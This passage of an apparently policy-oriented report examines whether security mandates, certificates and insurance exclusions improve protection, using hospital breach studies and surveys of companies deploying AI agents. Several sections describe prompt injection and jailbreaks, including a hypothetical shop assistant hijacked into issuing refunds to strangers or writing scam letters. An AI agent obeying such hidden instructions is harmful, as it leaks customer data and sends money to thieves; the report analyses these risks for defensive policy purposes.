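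Publicity also distorts the record. The one-dollar Chevrolet post attracted over 20 million views, according to Colombia One. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* lists eight reports on the prank and names the dealer as the harmed party, though it lost no car. The Cline entry, on a hijacking that put unwanted software on users' computers, has five. The number of reports measures how newsworthy an incident was, and a theft of refunds that a shop quietly absorbs is not very newsworthy.

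The rise in the database's incident numbers, from 622 for the Chevrolet prank to 1680 for Cline, doesn't measure a rise in danger, because over the same period companies put far more AI systems into use, journalists paid more attention, and the editors kept adding cases.

Developers' threat reports have a different bias. Anthropic can report misuse it detects on its own service, and it chooses what to publish. No developer can detect misuse by a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. A developer that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will also appear to have more of it than a competitor that does neither, which is one reason Claude appears so often in the extortion and espionage cases.

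Some victims have good reasons to stay silent. In the California class action over Grok's images, xAI wanted the women suing it to reveal their names. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that the judge let them remain anonymous because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable. Other women with the same fears may never have contacted a lawyer, and their cases would not appear in the court records or the databases.

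## What data security research shows about mandated controls

Researchers who study conventional data security have better records. American hospitals have answered yearly surveys about their security software, volunteers and non-profit groups have collected news of breaches since 2005, and states have passed different laws at different times. Economists can therefore compare thousands of organisations under different rules. However, they study hospital records and company networks, not AI systems, and they mostly count leaks, which are the incidents that the law already makes public.

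A rule can make organisations spend more without preventing any breaches, as may have happened with the British banks' security hardware. It can also prevent breaches but lead an organisation to neglect a worse danger. Whether rules raise spending, whether they reduce breaches and whether they distort priorities are therefore separate questions, and researchers have studied the first two much more than the third.

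### Laws that excused encrypted data

In the 2000s most American states began requiring companies to tell customers when their data leaked. Many of these laws exempted companies if the leaked data were encrypted. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, used this exemption to study whether encryption prevents breaches. They followed 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008, combining the hospitals' survey answers with a volunteer group's list of publicised breaches.

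Comparing breach rates at hospitals with and without encryption could be misleading, because hospitals with many patients and complicated computer systems have more data to lose and so more reason to encrypt. If these hospitals also suffer more breaches, encryption will look harmful even if it works. Miller and Tucker therefore needed a reason to encrypt that was unrelated to a hospital's own risk of a breach.

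Some states' breach notification laws had a blanket exemption for encrypted data, which applied even if the thief also had the key. Other states had a limited exemption or none. Legislators wrote these laws mostly with banks and shops in mind, so a blanket exemption gave hospitals an extra reason to buy encryption that was probably unrelated to how often hospitals in that state lost data.

| State law | Hospitals using encryption before the law | After the law |
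|---|---|---|
| Blanket exemption | 38% | 52% |
| No blanket exemption | 50% | 54% |
| Blanket exemption, but hospitals outside the law | 47% | 54% |
| No blanket exemption, hospitals outside the law | 50% | 58% |

Encryption spread fastest where hospitals could benefit from a blanket exemption. The exemption made no such difference in states whose breach law didn't apply to hospitals, which suggests that hospitals elsewhere were responding to it. But only seven states left hospitals out of their breach laws. The states with blanket exemptions also started with less encryption, so some of their hospitals may have been catching up.

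Miller and Tucker estimate that encryption raised the risk of a publicised breach by 1.5 percentage points among hospitals that adopted it because of the exemption, with a margin of error from 1.0 to 1.9 points. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had such a breach. Fraud rose, and they mostly blame dishonest employees. Equipment losses also rose with encryption in a simple comparison, but that increase was no longer statistically significant once Miller and Tucker used the exemption to isolate encryption's effect.

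Encryption doesn't stop an employee who has permission to read the files. Miller and Tucker suggest that hospitals also paid less attention to who had access, and staff took less care of laptops, once they believed the data were safe. In Detroit, a thief took a laptop containing details of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car. The nurse had kept the username and password for the encryption with the laptop.

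Miller and Tucker call these explanations speculative. They also suspect that hospitals install encryption less thoroughly for a legal benefit than to protect patients. They couldn't check this because the survey asked only whether a hospital used encryption, not how widely.

An increase of 1.5 percentage points on a base of 1.9% is surprisingly large for encryption software. The size depends on the statistical model, and an earlier version using a simpler model gave effects in the same direction that were implausibly large. The finding on fraud is based on only about 60 cases. Breach laws may also have helped the volunteers find more incidents. Miller and Tucker reran the analysis without 39 cases from official state databases and still found an increase of 1.2 points, but that wouldn't remove cases that journalists discovered because of a law.

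A count of breaches is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose a hospital loses 20 unencrypted laptops a year, and each loss does €10,000 of harm. After it encrypts them, careless staff lose 30, but thieves can read only three. Losses have risen by half, but the harm has fallen from €200,000 to €30,000. Miller and Tucker think it very likely that encryption limits the harm when someone steals data, but their data can't show whether patients ended up better or worse off.

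### Voluntary and mandated security

If hospitals do install security less carefully when the law requires it, voluntary spending should prevent more breaches than spending under pressure. Kwon and Johnson (2014) found roughly this pattern in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, which studied 2,386 American health care organisations between 2005 and 2009. They estimated how breach rates related to *proactive* investments, made before an organisation has a breach, and to *reactive* ones, made afterwards.

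Kwon and Johnson found that proactive investment was associated with fewer breaches, while reactive investment had no clear relationship with them. Outside pressure weakened the benefit of proactive investment. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a class summary of the paper, suggests this is because an organisation facing a mandate may try to satisfy the mandate instead of analysing its own threats. That explanation is close to the diversion view, but Kwon and Johnson measured breaches and security products, not how managers made decisions.

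Kwon and Johnson's appendix suggests that security mandates may reduce breaches even if extra spending achieves less under them. In one version of the analysis, based on the estimated cost of each organisation's security products, each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4% lower breach rate where no law applied, but only about 1% lower where one did. The law itself was associated with a breach rate almost 80% lower for an organisation with no security spending. A hospital under a legal mandate could therefore gain little from its next security purchase and still be safer than a hospital without a mandate.

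Diminishing returns might explain both results. If a law had already made hospitals fix their worst weaknesses, further spending would have less to prevent. The hospitals may also have differed in ways that the data don't capture. Organisations that invest before anything goes wrong probably have more attentive managers too. Kwon and Johnson corrected statistically for this kind of self-selection, but no correction can account for every difference.

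The benefit of a mandate may also depend on how good an organisation's security already is. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 243 hospitals and divided them by operational maturity, or roughly how well developed their security work was. Compliance significantly improved actual security in the less mature hospitals but had no effect in the mature ones. The study measured compliance as the hospitals themselves perceived it, so managers who overrated their hospital could have distorted the results.

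This fits the argument that compliance sets a minimum level of security. A hospital with no security programme learns something from a list of required controls, while one with an experienced team probably knows most of the list already. Two people could therefore describe the same rule's effect quite differently and both be right about their own employers.

Federal certification of electronic records also had mixed results. The government paid hospitals that adopted electronic records and attested to their "meaningful use", which included protecting patients' data. Hospitals that attested to the first stage had fewer external breaches in the short term than comparable hospitals, but they didn't keep improving the following year. Accidental breaches inside these hospitals increased at first and eventually fell, so a one-year study would have suggested that certification made them worse. Attestation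 had no apparent link with malicious breaches by insiders.

### Why more security can go with more breaches

The mandated security at Kwon and Johnson's hospitals seemed to do some good. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, started from the more discouraging observation that organisations kept spending more on security while breaches became more frequent and severe. They counted up to ten security technologies at each hospital, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners. The average rose from about one technology in 2005 to about four in 2013.

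Their explanation is *symbolic adoption*, which means installing a control for appearances without building it into daily work. They compare it to a house with a burglar alarm sticker in the window and no alarm. *Substantive adoption* means training staff to use the control and connecting it to everything else the organisation does.

Angst and colleagues could not observe whether hospital staff actually used the technology. They had yearly data on more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, and they used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. The risk rose steeply for one group and stayed fairly flat for the other after 2006. They called the first group symbolic adopters and the second substantive adopters.

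Angst and colleagues had some grounds for calling the hospitals with rising risk symbolic adopters. These hospitals tended to be older and smaller, to belong to smaller hospital groups, and to be run for profit or by a religious organisation. The researchers had expected all of this from the theory of symbolic adoption. They had also expected, from the same theory, that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, but these were more likely to belong to the other group.

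Among the symbolic adopters, risk rose faster at hospitals with more security technology. Among the substantive adopters, more technology didn't reduce risk over time, contrary to the researchers' prediction. At best, substantive adoption seemed to keep risk from rising.

The argument is partly circular. The model classified a hospital as a symbolic adopter because of its breaches, so the same breaches can't prove that its managers only cared about appearances. A small, old hospital with outdated computers and two overworked technicians might have breaches even if the technicians take security very seriously. Someone would have had to visit the hospital and find out whether anyone read the alerts to distinguish between these explanations.

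Another problem is how Angst and colleagues counted breaches. When a hospital group had a breach, they recorded one for every hospital in the group, so one incident at a group of 100 hospitals could appear in the data 100 times. They did this because most of the hospitals used a type of patient index that links records across a group. They found 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, whereas Kwon and Johnson found 234 over the same period.

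Symbolic adoption may also have been rare. In the model, symbolic adopters' yearly breach risk by 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than that of the other hospitals. But only about 2% of all hospitals had a recorded breach that year, so at most about one hospital in 18 could have had a risk that high. The finding is sometimes useful as a warning, but it doesn't suggest that most hospitals were symbolic adopters.

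Security and breaches might increase together simply because companies often buy security after an attack, and those that attract attackers have more reason to buy it. To check whether the order of events explained their results, Angst and colleagues compared breaches with technology from earlier and later years, and the results changed little. That check doesn't account for hospitals that had more security because they were always more tempting targets.

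Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, found the same misleading pattern in Israel, where companies with more security controls were more likely to have dealt with an attack in the past year. The data came from a mandatory official survey from 2020 and 2021, which had a response rate of 81%.

To isolate the effect of the controls, Gandal and colleagues used government security guidance issued in June 2017, well before the period the survey covered. Of the 993 companies that knew about the guidance, 384 said they had fully implemented it. The researchers treated this as a sign of vigilance, reasoning that vigilant companies would have installed controls before an attack. Among companies with all the basic controls, 47% of those that had followed the guidance had an incident, compared with 65% of those that hadn't.

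Those basic controls were strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption. The companies most at risk were large, had high revenues, and used online sales and cloud services. For these companies, Gandal and colleagues estimate that having all six controls reduced the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%, and that using 18 of the survey's 20 controls instead of 13 reduced it from 81% to 58%.

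This is some of the best evidence that ordinary security works, but the estimates are imprecise. If the controls had no effect, an effect at least this strong in either direction would appear by chance 9% of the time, above the usual threshold of 5%. A conventional margin of error around the 38-point reduction runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of 5. Gandal and colleagues note that the result passes a one-sided test, which checks only for a reduction in incidents.

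The survey also counted attempted attacks as incidents if a company had to handle them, so the figures don't show how many attacks succeeded. Only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported any harm, too few for the researchers to analyse. Vigilant companies may also take other sensible measures that the survey didn't ask about, such as keeping less data, in which case the results overstate the effect of the six controls.

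The Israeli results also concern controls rather than mandates. Most companies that knew about the guidance hadn't fully followed it, and the survey left out finance, health care and education because other authorities regulate them. The study doesn't show how companies would behave if a government required the six controls, although a government could read it as a good reason to require them.

How people use a control probably matters as well. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, a study of 260 US-listed companies over eight years, finds that investing in security measures may not prevent breaches unless the company is also aware of the threats. According to Gandal and colleagues, the study measured awareness by how often security-related words appeared in a company's regulatory filings. Lawyers usually help write these filings, so the count may partly measure legal caution.

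### Laws that reduced breaches or identity theft

Some of the more favourable evidence concerns combinations of rules. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) compared two kinds of American regulation using breaches from 2000 to 2010. Federal rules for health care and finance set general goals and let each organisation write its own security plan. State breach laws are more specific in practice, because they let a company avoid notifying its customers if it encrypts their data, which is in effect an instruction to encrypt.

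Thaw found that combining specific security requirements with a requirement that organisations make their own security plans prevented breaches substantially better than either did alone. This is plausibly because a specific requirement forces an organisation that would otherwise do nothing to act, while its own plan can cover dangers that the requirement leaves out. Shavell's argument for combining regulation with liability is similar, although Thaw compared two types of regulation and didn't measure how much companies paid in damages.

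The groups Thaw compared differed before the state laws took effect. Banks and hospitals were already under federal rules, and they differ from shops and software companies in the data they hold and who attacks them. The state laws also made many more breaches public, which complicates comparing breaches before and after the laws.

Miller and Tucker's results don't fit well with Thaw's. The hospitals they studied were already under federal rules, so on Thaw's results, adding a state breach law should have helped. Miller and Tucker found that these laws made no measurable difference to publicised breaches overall. They warn that the laws may have prevented some breaches while making others easier to discover, which would hide the benefit. If so, researchers may never be able to measure that benefit properly from public reports.

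Identity theft is a more direct measure of harm than the number of breaches. Miller and Tucker cite 2008 work by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues as finding that breach laws had only weak effects on identity theft. Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti published a version of that work in 2011, using consumers' reports to the Federal Trade Commission up to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

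That benefit is modest, and it may not have come from companies improving their security. A customer who gets a letter about a leak can cancel a card or watch for loans in their name, so the law can reduce harm even if the number of leaks stays the same. This is an argument for notifying victims of attacks on AI systems, whether or not a duty to notify makes deployers more careful.

The details of a breach law may matter more than whether a state has one. Woutersen (2017) studied how long organisations that had a data breach between 2010 and 2016 went before the next one. The gap was longer in states that required companies to notify consumer reporting agencies, which keep people's credit records. *Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) also compares provisions that vary by state and attributes reductions in breaches to stricter sanctions. Woutersen worked on both papers,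 so they aren't fully independent. An organisation might also go longer without another public breach because it got better at hiding breaches.

### What rules lead companies to neglect

Researchers can't tell whether a rule distorts an organisation's priorities unless they know what it would have protected without the rule. None of the hospital surveys recorded that. Miller and Tucker argue that blanket exemptions may have led hospitals to concentrate on encryption and neglect controls on which employees could open patients' records. The increase in fraud fits this explanation, and the multitask theory predicts the same kind of neglect. But Miller and Tucker had no data on access controls or staff training, so they could only infer the neglect from the fraud.

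Thaw has more direct evidence, from interviews with heads of information security at large multinational companies. State breach laws made companies rely less on technical professionals, while the federal rules that let organisations write their own plans made them rely more on those professionals. Thaw likens the result to locking the bank vault and leaving a back window open. This is the closest the older research comes to observing diversion, but the interviewees were technical executives, who have an obvious interest in saying that companies should listen to technical people.

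Other interviews suggest that companies don't choose their defences very systematically. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which executives often based security spending on frameworks they had to follow for compliance, and learned only haphazardly which investments had worked. They also cite a study in which Finnish security managers tended to follow what other companies did. Without a flawed framework to follow, a company might have copied a competitor with worse security.

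The frameworks do have flaws. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three American standards, for federal tax records, payment cards and the electricity grid, line by line for problems that would remain even if an organisation complied perfectly. The six researchers, who had an average of 14 years' experience in security, found 148. Some instructions were ambiguous or left out necessary steps, some were impossible to enforce, and some would expose sensitive data if followed.

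Four outside experts then judged 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36, meaning they had seen the problem or its consequences themselves, considered another ten plausible in other organisations, and rejected three. The researchers chose the 49 partly at random but prioritised the most serious, so the experts might have confirmed a smaller share of the other 99. Only one or two experts reviewed each standard, though one had helped write the electricity standard and might have been expected to defend it.

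Stevens and colleagues assumed that organisations follow a standard literally, and all four experts had seen auditors use one as a line-by-line checklist. One participating organisation had 10% of its workforce doing nothing but compliance. The retailer Target passed an audit under the payment card standard in September 2013 and suffered a huge breach two months later. But Stevens and colleagues didn't compare companies that follow a standard with companies that don't, or count attacks, so a standard with dozens of gaps could still be much better than none.

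The researchers' work led to one change in the payment card standard, but they also found that there was no proper way to report a flaw in a standard. Similarly, researchers who find jailbreaks often have nobody to report them to.

Many companies do more than the standard requires. In *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) surveyed 40 security professionals in essential services such as electricity, health care and finance. Of these, 37 said their organisations had taken measures the rules didn't require, and only ten thought compliance was enough for basic security. The extra measures included two-factor authentication, regular reviews of who had access to what, and searches for attackers who might already be inside the network.

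This suggests that some companies do more than the rules require, though the sample probably favours conscientious organisations. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media, and asked participants to suggest others. Participants also decided for themselves whether a measure went beyond the rules. The researchers checked many of these answers and agreed with nearly all, but some standards were too vague to judge whether a measure exceeded them.

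Why companies adopted the extra measures is more relevant to priorities than how many did. Organisations often acted after a security incident, to reduce costs, on an outside expert's recommendation, or at an executive's request. None of these reasons reliably directs effort towards the most harmful threat. A company that responds to its own incidents will strengthen whatever attackers exploited last time, and an executive may be reacting to news of a leak that embarrassed a rival.

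Some researchers advise companies to observe attacks before deciding where to spend, so that they don't waste money on imaginary dangers. Eric Johnson, who worked on the hospital studies with Kwon, describes this advice in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* and replies that looking for weaknesses in advance helps an organisation learn. Another objection applies to AI, because a deployer whose agent robs strangers may never hear about it and could wait indefinitely for an attack to observe.

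### What carries over to companies using AI

The hospital evidence shows most clearly that organisations will buy a control if the law rewards them for having it. If a state excused Pellow from telling customers about a leak as long as its assistant had an approved output filter, Pellow would very likely buy one. But strong encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, whereas attackers can often find wording that gets past a filter. The exemption could therefore excuse Pellow even when a thief had taken readable addresses. Like a liability shield, it would work better if it required limiting which records the assistant can open.

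The Israeli evidence applies quite directly to part of the problem, because companies using AI also have passwords and out-of-date servers. The Drift thieves needed only stolen credentials. But two-factor authentication doesn't help when a hidden instruction takes over an agent that is properly logged in and allowed to send money.

Compliance may be most useful to companies that are new to running agents, as it was to hospitals with immature security. This is a guess based on 243 hospitals. It also isn't obvious which companies count as immature. A bank that has protected customer databases for 30 years may have no idea how to supervise an agent that reads invoices.

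Symbolic adoption should be easier to detect in an AI system than it was in hospitals. A regulator could attack the system itself, and could also arrange a suspicious but harmless test payment to see whether the employee who is supposed to approve payments notices. The regulator would then not have to infer from later breaches whether a deployer's human oversight was real.

The research applies least well to attacks that aren't leaks. Breach databases don't include scam letters sent to pensioners, and they usually don't include stolen refunds, so even a flawless study of hospital records couldn't show whether deployers neglect these attacks. The researchers mostly studied duties to notify people and lists of controls, and none of them isolated the effect of making companies pay more in damages. A notice can lead to a lawsuit, so some of a breach law's effect comes from liability, but nobody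 has measured that part separately.

A better test may soon be possible. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require security and oversight for systems that screen job applicants, but not for ordinary office agents. Researchers could recruit companies that use both, and similar companies that use only an office agent. The researchers could test how easily a hidden instruction makes each office agent send money to the wrong account, both before and after the duties start. If office agents improved more slowly at the companies with hiring systems, the law would probably have drawn effort away from them. If they improved faster, the new duties would have helped protect systems that the law doesn't cover.

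## What companies deploying AI protect, and why

Surveys of security chiefs are the most direct evidence so far of what deployers protect. In these surveys, many more companies have AI policies than have technical defences against hijacked agents. The surveys provide much less evidence of companies' reasons, because the questions were mostly about which controls a company had, not why it chose them.

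### Policies before technical defences

In March 2026 the consultancy BCG surveyed 302 heads of information security. Of the 70 who answered the relevant question, 41% had formal AI governance processes in use and 16% used software to detect prompt injection, according to BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026). BCG's article about the survey gives similar figures right after describing a sample of about 300, and doesn't mention the smaller group.

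| Control (70 respondents) | In use | Piloting | On radar | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal AI governance | 41% | 31% | 24% | 3% |
| Monitoring and logging of agents | 23% | 37% | 36% | 4% |
| Guardrails for agents' actions | 17% | 34% | 31% | 17% |
| Prompt injection detection | 16% | 27% | 44% | 13% |
| Management of agents' accounts and permissions | 13% | 31% | 41% | 14% |

The percentages amount to about 29 companies with formal governance and 11 with injection detection. If the 70 were a random sample, the true shares could plausibly be from 31% to 53% for governance and from 9% to 26% for detection. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. BCG also reports that the 18 companies with seven or more AI controls suffered less from AI-related threats than the 26 with three or fewer, but the first group may simply be better run. BCG sells security advice, so it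 benefits when readers conclude that their security needs improvement.

Check Point, a security vendor, found much the same pattern in a larger survey of 1,042 professionals, published in early 2026 and reported by the technology news site TechInformed. Of their organisations, 45% had documented AI security policies, but only 14% actively enforced and audited them. Just 17% had broadly deployed runtime controls, which check what an AI system reads, writes and does while it is running. More than half had no formal security testing for generative AI applications or tested them only ad hoc. This looks similar to the symbolic adoption seen in hospitals, although companies with new policies may not have reached their first audit.

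The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. That 64% is made up of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that did so only once. The percentages don't show whether an assessment meant attacking the tool or reading a supplier's answers to a questionnaire. The sample also extended beyond companies. AB magazine describes it as 804 executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector security leaders from 92 countries.

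### Leaks at the top of the list

If the diversion view is right, deployers should worry most about leaks, and surveys indicate that they do. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 34% of respondents named data leaks as their leading concern about generative AI, up from 22% the year before. The share naming attackers' growing abilities fell from 47% to 29%. In BCG's survey, 65% expected to spend more on data security products, putting these products near the top of the list of planned spending increases.

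But leaks are also common. The average company in BCG's survey reported 25 leaks of sensitive data to generative AI tools in a year. That might lead a security chief to put leaks first even without privacy law, especially if the data included the company's own secrets. Fewer respondents also planned to spend more on governance, risk and compliance products (38%) than on data security. If they were mainly buying evidence for regulators, one might expect the opposite.

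In the Check Point survey, only 15% of organisations had deployed and enforced data loss prevention tools configured for AI, slightly fewer than the 17% with broad runtime controls. This result is harder to reconcile with the diversion view. If fear of privacy law were drawing engineers away from securing agents and towards preventing leaks, protection against leaks should be well ahead. The comparison is rough, because the two questions are worded differently and some runtime controls also catch leaks, but it suggests that most companies have neglected both.

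Few surveys ask about motives, and those that do ask about security in general. The World Economic Forum found that geopolitics had the most influence on how organisations reduce cyber risk. It also found that 58% of respondents thought security regulation raises awareness on company boards, and 55% thought it produces real improvements in security. This supports the investment view and fits Hughes's experience that managers listen when a requirement applies. But security chiefs gain influence and money from such rules, so they are not neutral judges of them. The best academic evidence on motives is still the survey of 40 security professionals by Stevens and colleagues, which wasn't about AI.

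Legal concerns can also change a deployer's settings without anyone ranking attacks, because a supplier, certifier or insurer has already decided what the deployer must do.

### A copyright promise that requires a jailbreak filter

Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright and similar claims over what its AI products generate. The version of its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* in force in April 2026 extends this protection to customers that build their own applications on Azure OpenAI Service only if they instruct the model not to infringe copyright, test whether the application reproduces other people's material, and keep the test results.

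Customers that use the service mainly for open-ended writing or for code also need a filter that recognises protected text or code, and a second filter against jailbreaks. The jailbreak filter "must be configured on in filter mode", so flagging a suspected jailbreak isn't enough. A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must prove that it met every requirement.

In 2024, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* described jailbreak detection as optional and off by default. Legal concerns about copyright gave companies a reason to turn it on, even if they would never have done so for security. The filter may then also block requests for insults or a fraudulent letter, which is the kind of side benefit that defenders of the investment view expect.

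However, the terms base their requirements on the risk of a copyright claim, not on how much harm the system could do. They set no extra requirements for image generation or for "all other use cases". A tool that drafts advertisements therefore needs the jailbreak filter, but Pellow's assistant, which mainly looks up orders and issues refunds, might not, even though a jailbreak of the assistant could do far more damage. The terms don't mention instructions hidden in documents or limit how much money an agent can send. Pellow's engineer could spend a week assembling the copyright test report without making the refund tool any safer.

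Companies that buy a finished Copilot assistant have less to do because Microsoft sets the safeguards. They lose Microsoft's copyright protection if they disable or evade the built-in filters, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained*.

### What two certificates test

A company can also buy a certificate to show customers, regulators or a court that it takes AI risks seriously. Certification to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) lists some of the standard's controls: a regularly reviewed AI policy, assigned responsibilities, a way for staff to report concerns, records of data and tools, and a process for assessing a system's impact. NIST's comparison, based on the standard's final draft, also lists procedures for assessing and treating risks.

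An auditor can check all of these without attacking anything. A careful company might discover the weakness in its refund tool while assessing risks, but a careless one that missed it could also get the certificate with a persuasive assessment, because the standard sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes much closer to measuring security. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, reproduces the July 2026 version. The standard calls for outside testers to attack a system at least every three months, using jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to misuse its tools. Pellow's five attacks would fare as follows.

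| Attack on Pellow's assistant | What AIUC-1 asks for |
|---|---|
| Insults a shopper | Safeguards and quarterly outside tests for offensive and angry output |
| Reveals a customer's address | Limits on data access, and tests of whether tools reach restricted information |
| Says a rival sells stolen goods | General safeguards and tests for offensive or deceptive output |
| Sends refunds to a stranger | Approved tools only, transaction caps, logs and quarterly outside tests |
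| Writes letters for swindling pensioners | Nothing specific to fraud, but a company can add it to its own list of risks |

AIUC gives the refund tool serious attention, using an unauthorised refund as its example of how to collect evidence that a control works. But human approval for sensitive actions is only a supplementary control. Off-topic output, such as political discussion, is embarrassing but harmless, yet it is due for testing every three months, as often as failures that could drain an account.

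AIUC-1 follows the upstream view on help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, since the main evidence it asks for is the model developer's own test results. Again, neither company covers the pensioners. The plans AIUC-1 requires for harmful or false output also concern harm to customers, and the pensioners aren't Pellow's customers.

According to Schellman, an accredited auditor, AIUC's team helps a company fix gaps and then runs the technical tests before the auditor completes the assessment. AIUC also issues the certificate under its own scheme. Sellers who pay for their own evaluation may look for an easy one, as Anderson found with the Common Criteria. In AIUC's scheme, the tester has also helped the company prepare. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assessors can create "correlated false confidence".

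Companies buy certificates partly for legal reasons. John Bautista, a lawyer who helped create AIUC-1, told Fortune (2025) that "there's a ton of legal ambiguities that hold up adoption" of AI, and offered a single standard as the answer. He was partly promoting the standard, but his pitch shows that its creators expect customers to worry about legal uncertainty. The difference between the two certificates would matter even more if lawmakers gave holders of one of them a liability shield.

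### Insurance that excludes AI

Certification can also help a company get insurance. AiNews reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, introduced insurance for voice agents. An agent is eligible only if it has AIUC-1 certification, which includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks. This requirement gives deployers a financial reason to fix the problems the tests find.

Many conventional insurers, by contrast, are moving away from covering AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and that creates content or responses. The law firm Fenwick explains that the exclusions remove cover for bodily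 injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.

Nobody yet knows how many companies are affected by insurers' AI exclusions. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a September report by the research institute RAND. Verisk's standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted these exclusions. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

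An exclusion could lead a deployer to prioritize the wrong attack. General liability policies usually treat defamation as a personal or advertising injury. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that Pellow's rival sues over the slur, at a cost of €100,000. If insurance covers all but the first €5,000, Pellow's expected cost is €100 a year. With the exclusion it is €2,000, 20 times as much, though the slur does no more harm than before. The cost of stolen refunds stays the same, because a general liability policy wouldn't have repaid Pellow's own money.

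That can only happen if Pellow notices, since a company won't change its defences because of renewal documents it hasn't read. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, adds that many have lost cover anyway.

Other insurers do cover AI losses, and some of their policies cover risks much closer to those that agents pose. RAND found that Coalition's cover includes AI-related security failures and fraudulent instructions to transfer money. AXA XL's cover for companies that develop their own AI applications includes violations of the EU AI Act. The largest group of insurers has taken no position, so their customers may discover what a policy covers only after a loss. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026)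 reports that AXA XL has named four kinds of AI loss, including a data breach and deepfake payment fraud, that would each involve different policies. A single hijacked office agent could both leak files and pay a thief, and its owner might have to satisfy two insurers with different conditions.

Insurers could charge less for controls that prevent expensive attacks, but only if they can observe a company's precautions, as Shavell showed, and know which ones work. EconoFact notes that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents, and RAND's counts show that the available records could mislead them. Of 249 generative AI lawsuits, 150 concerned intellectual property or improper training, mostly in claims against developers. Of 713 public incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. An insurer relying on the lawsuits would ask deployers about copyright, and one relying on the incidents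 would ask about fake videos, but neither would have much reason to ask whether an agent has a spending limit.

### New York City's hiring law

All of this assumes that companies respond to legal pressure. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, suggests that they may not when enforcement is weak. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have them independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers discrimination, not attacks, but it is one of the few AI rules for deployers that researchers have been able to check compliance with from outside.

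Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer could avoid the audit by having its lawyer describe the tool as one factor among many, without changing how the tool works.

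The state's comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. City officials had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

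Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. Employers have a strong reason to comply if they expect an inspector to notice violations, but not if they expect that applicants who try to complain by phone won't get through. Both the diversion view and the investment view depend on the rule changing what companies do, and a rule on paper may be too weak to do that.

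The city has since agreed to improve how it handles complaints and reviews. DLA Piper advises employers to inventory their tools, check their audits and document their compliance. It also suggests having outside lawyers run a privileged review, which the employer might be able to keep out of court. If employers follow that advice, stricter enforcement will first create more legal work, though some of those reviews should also lead to better audits. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of how such tools affect employees, which the original audits of selection rates couldn't show.

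### Other reasons for the gap

Deployers could have more policies than technical defences even if they had no legal worries. A small team can write a policy in a few days, but monitoring an agent takes software, engineers and someone to read the alerts. A sensible company may also write the policy first, because it has to decide who is responsible for an agent before anyone can approve limits on it.

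Prompt injection detectors are also imperfect. In the Check Point survey, only 22% of respondents rated their web application firewalls, which filter traffic to online software, as effective against prompt injection, and 71% reported more false alarms. A careful deployer that follows David C's advice might skip the detector and restrict its agent instead, so low adoption of detectors is weak evidence of bad priorities.

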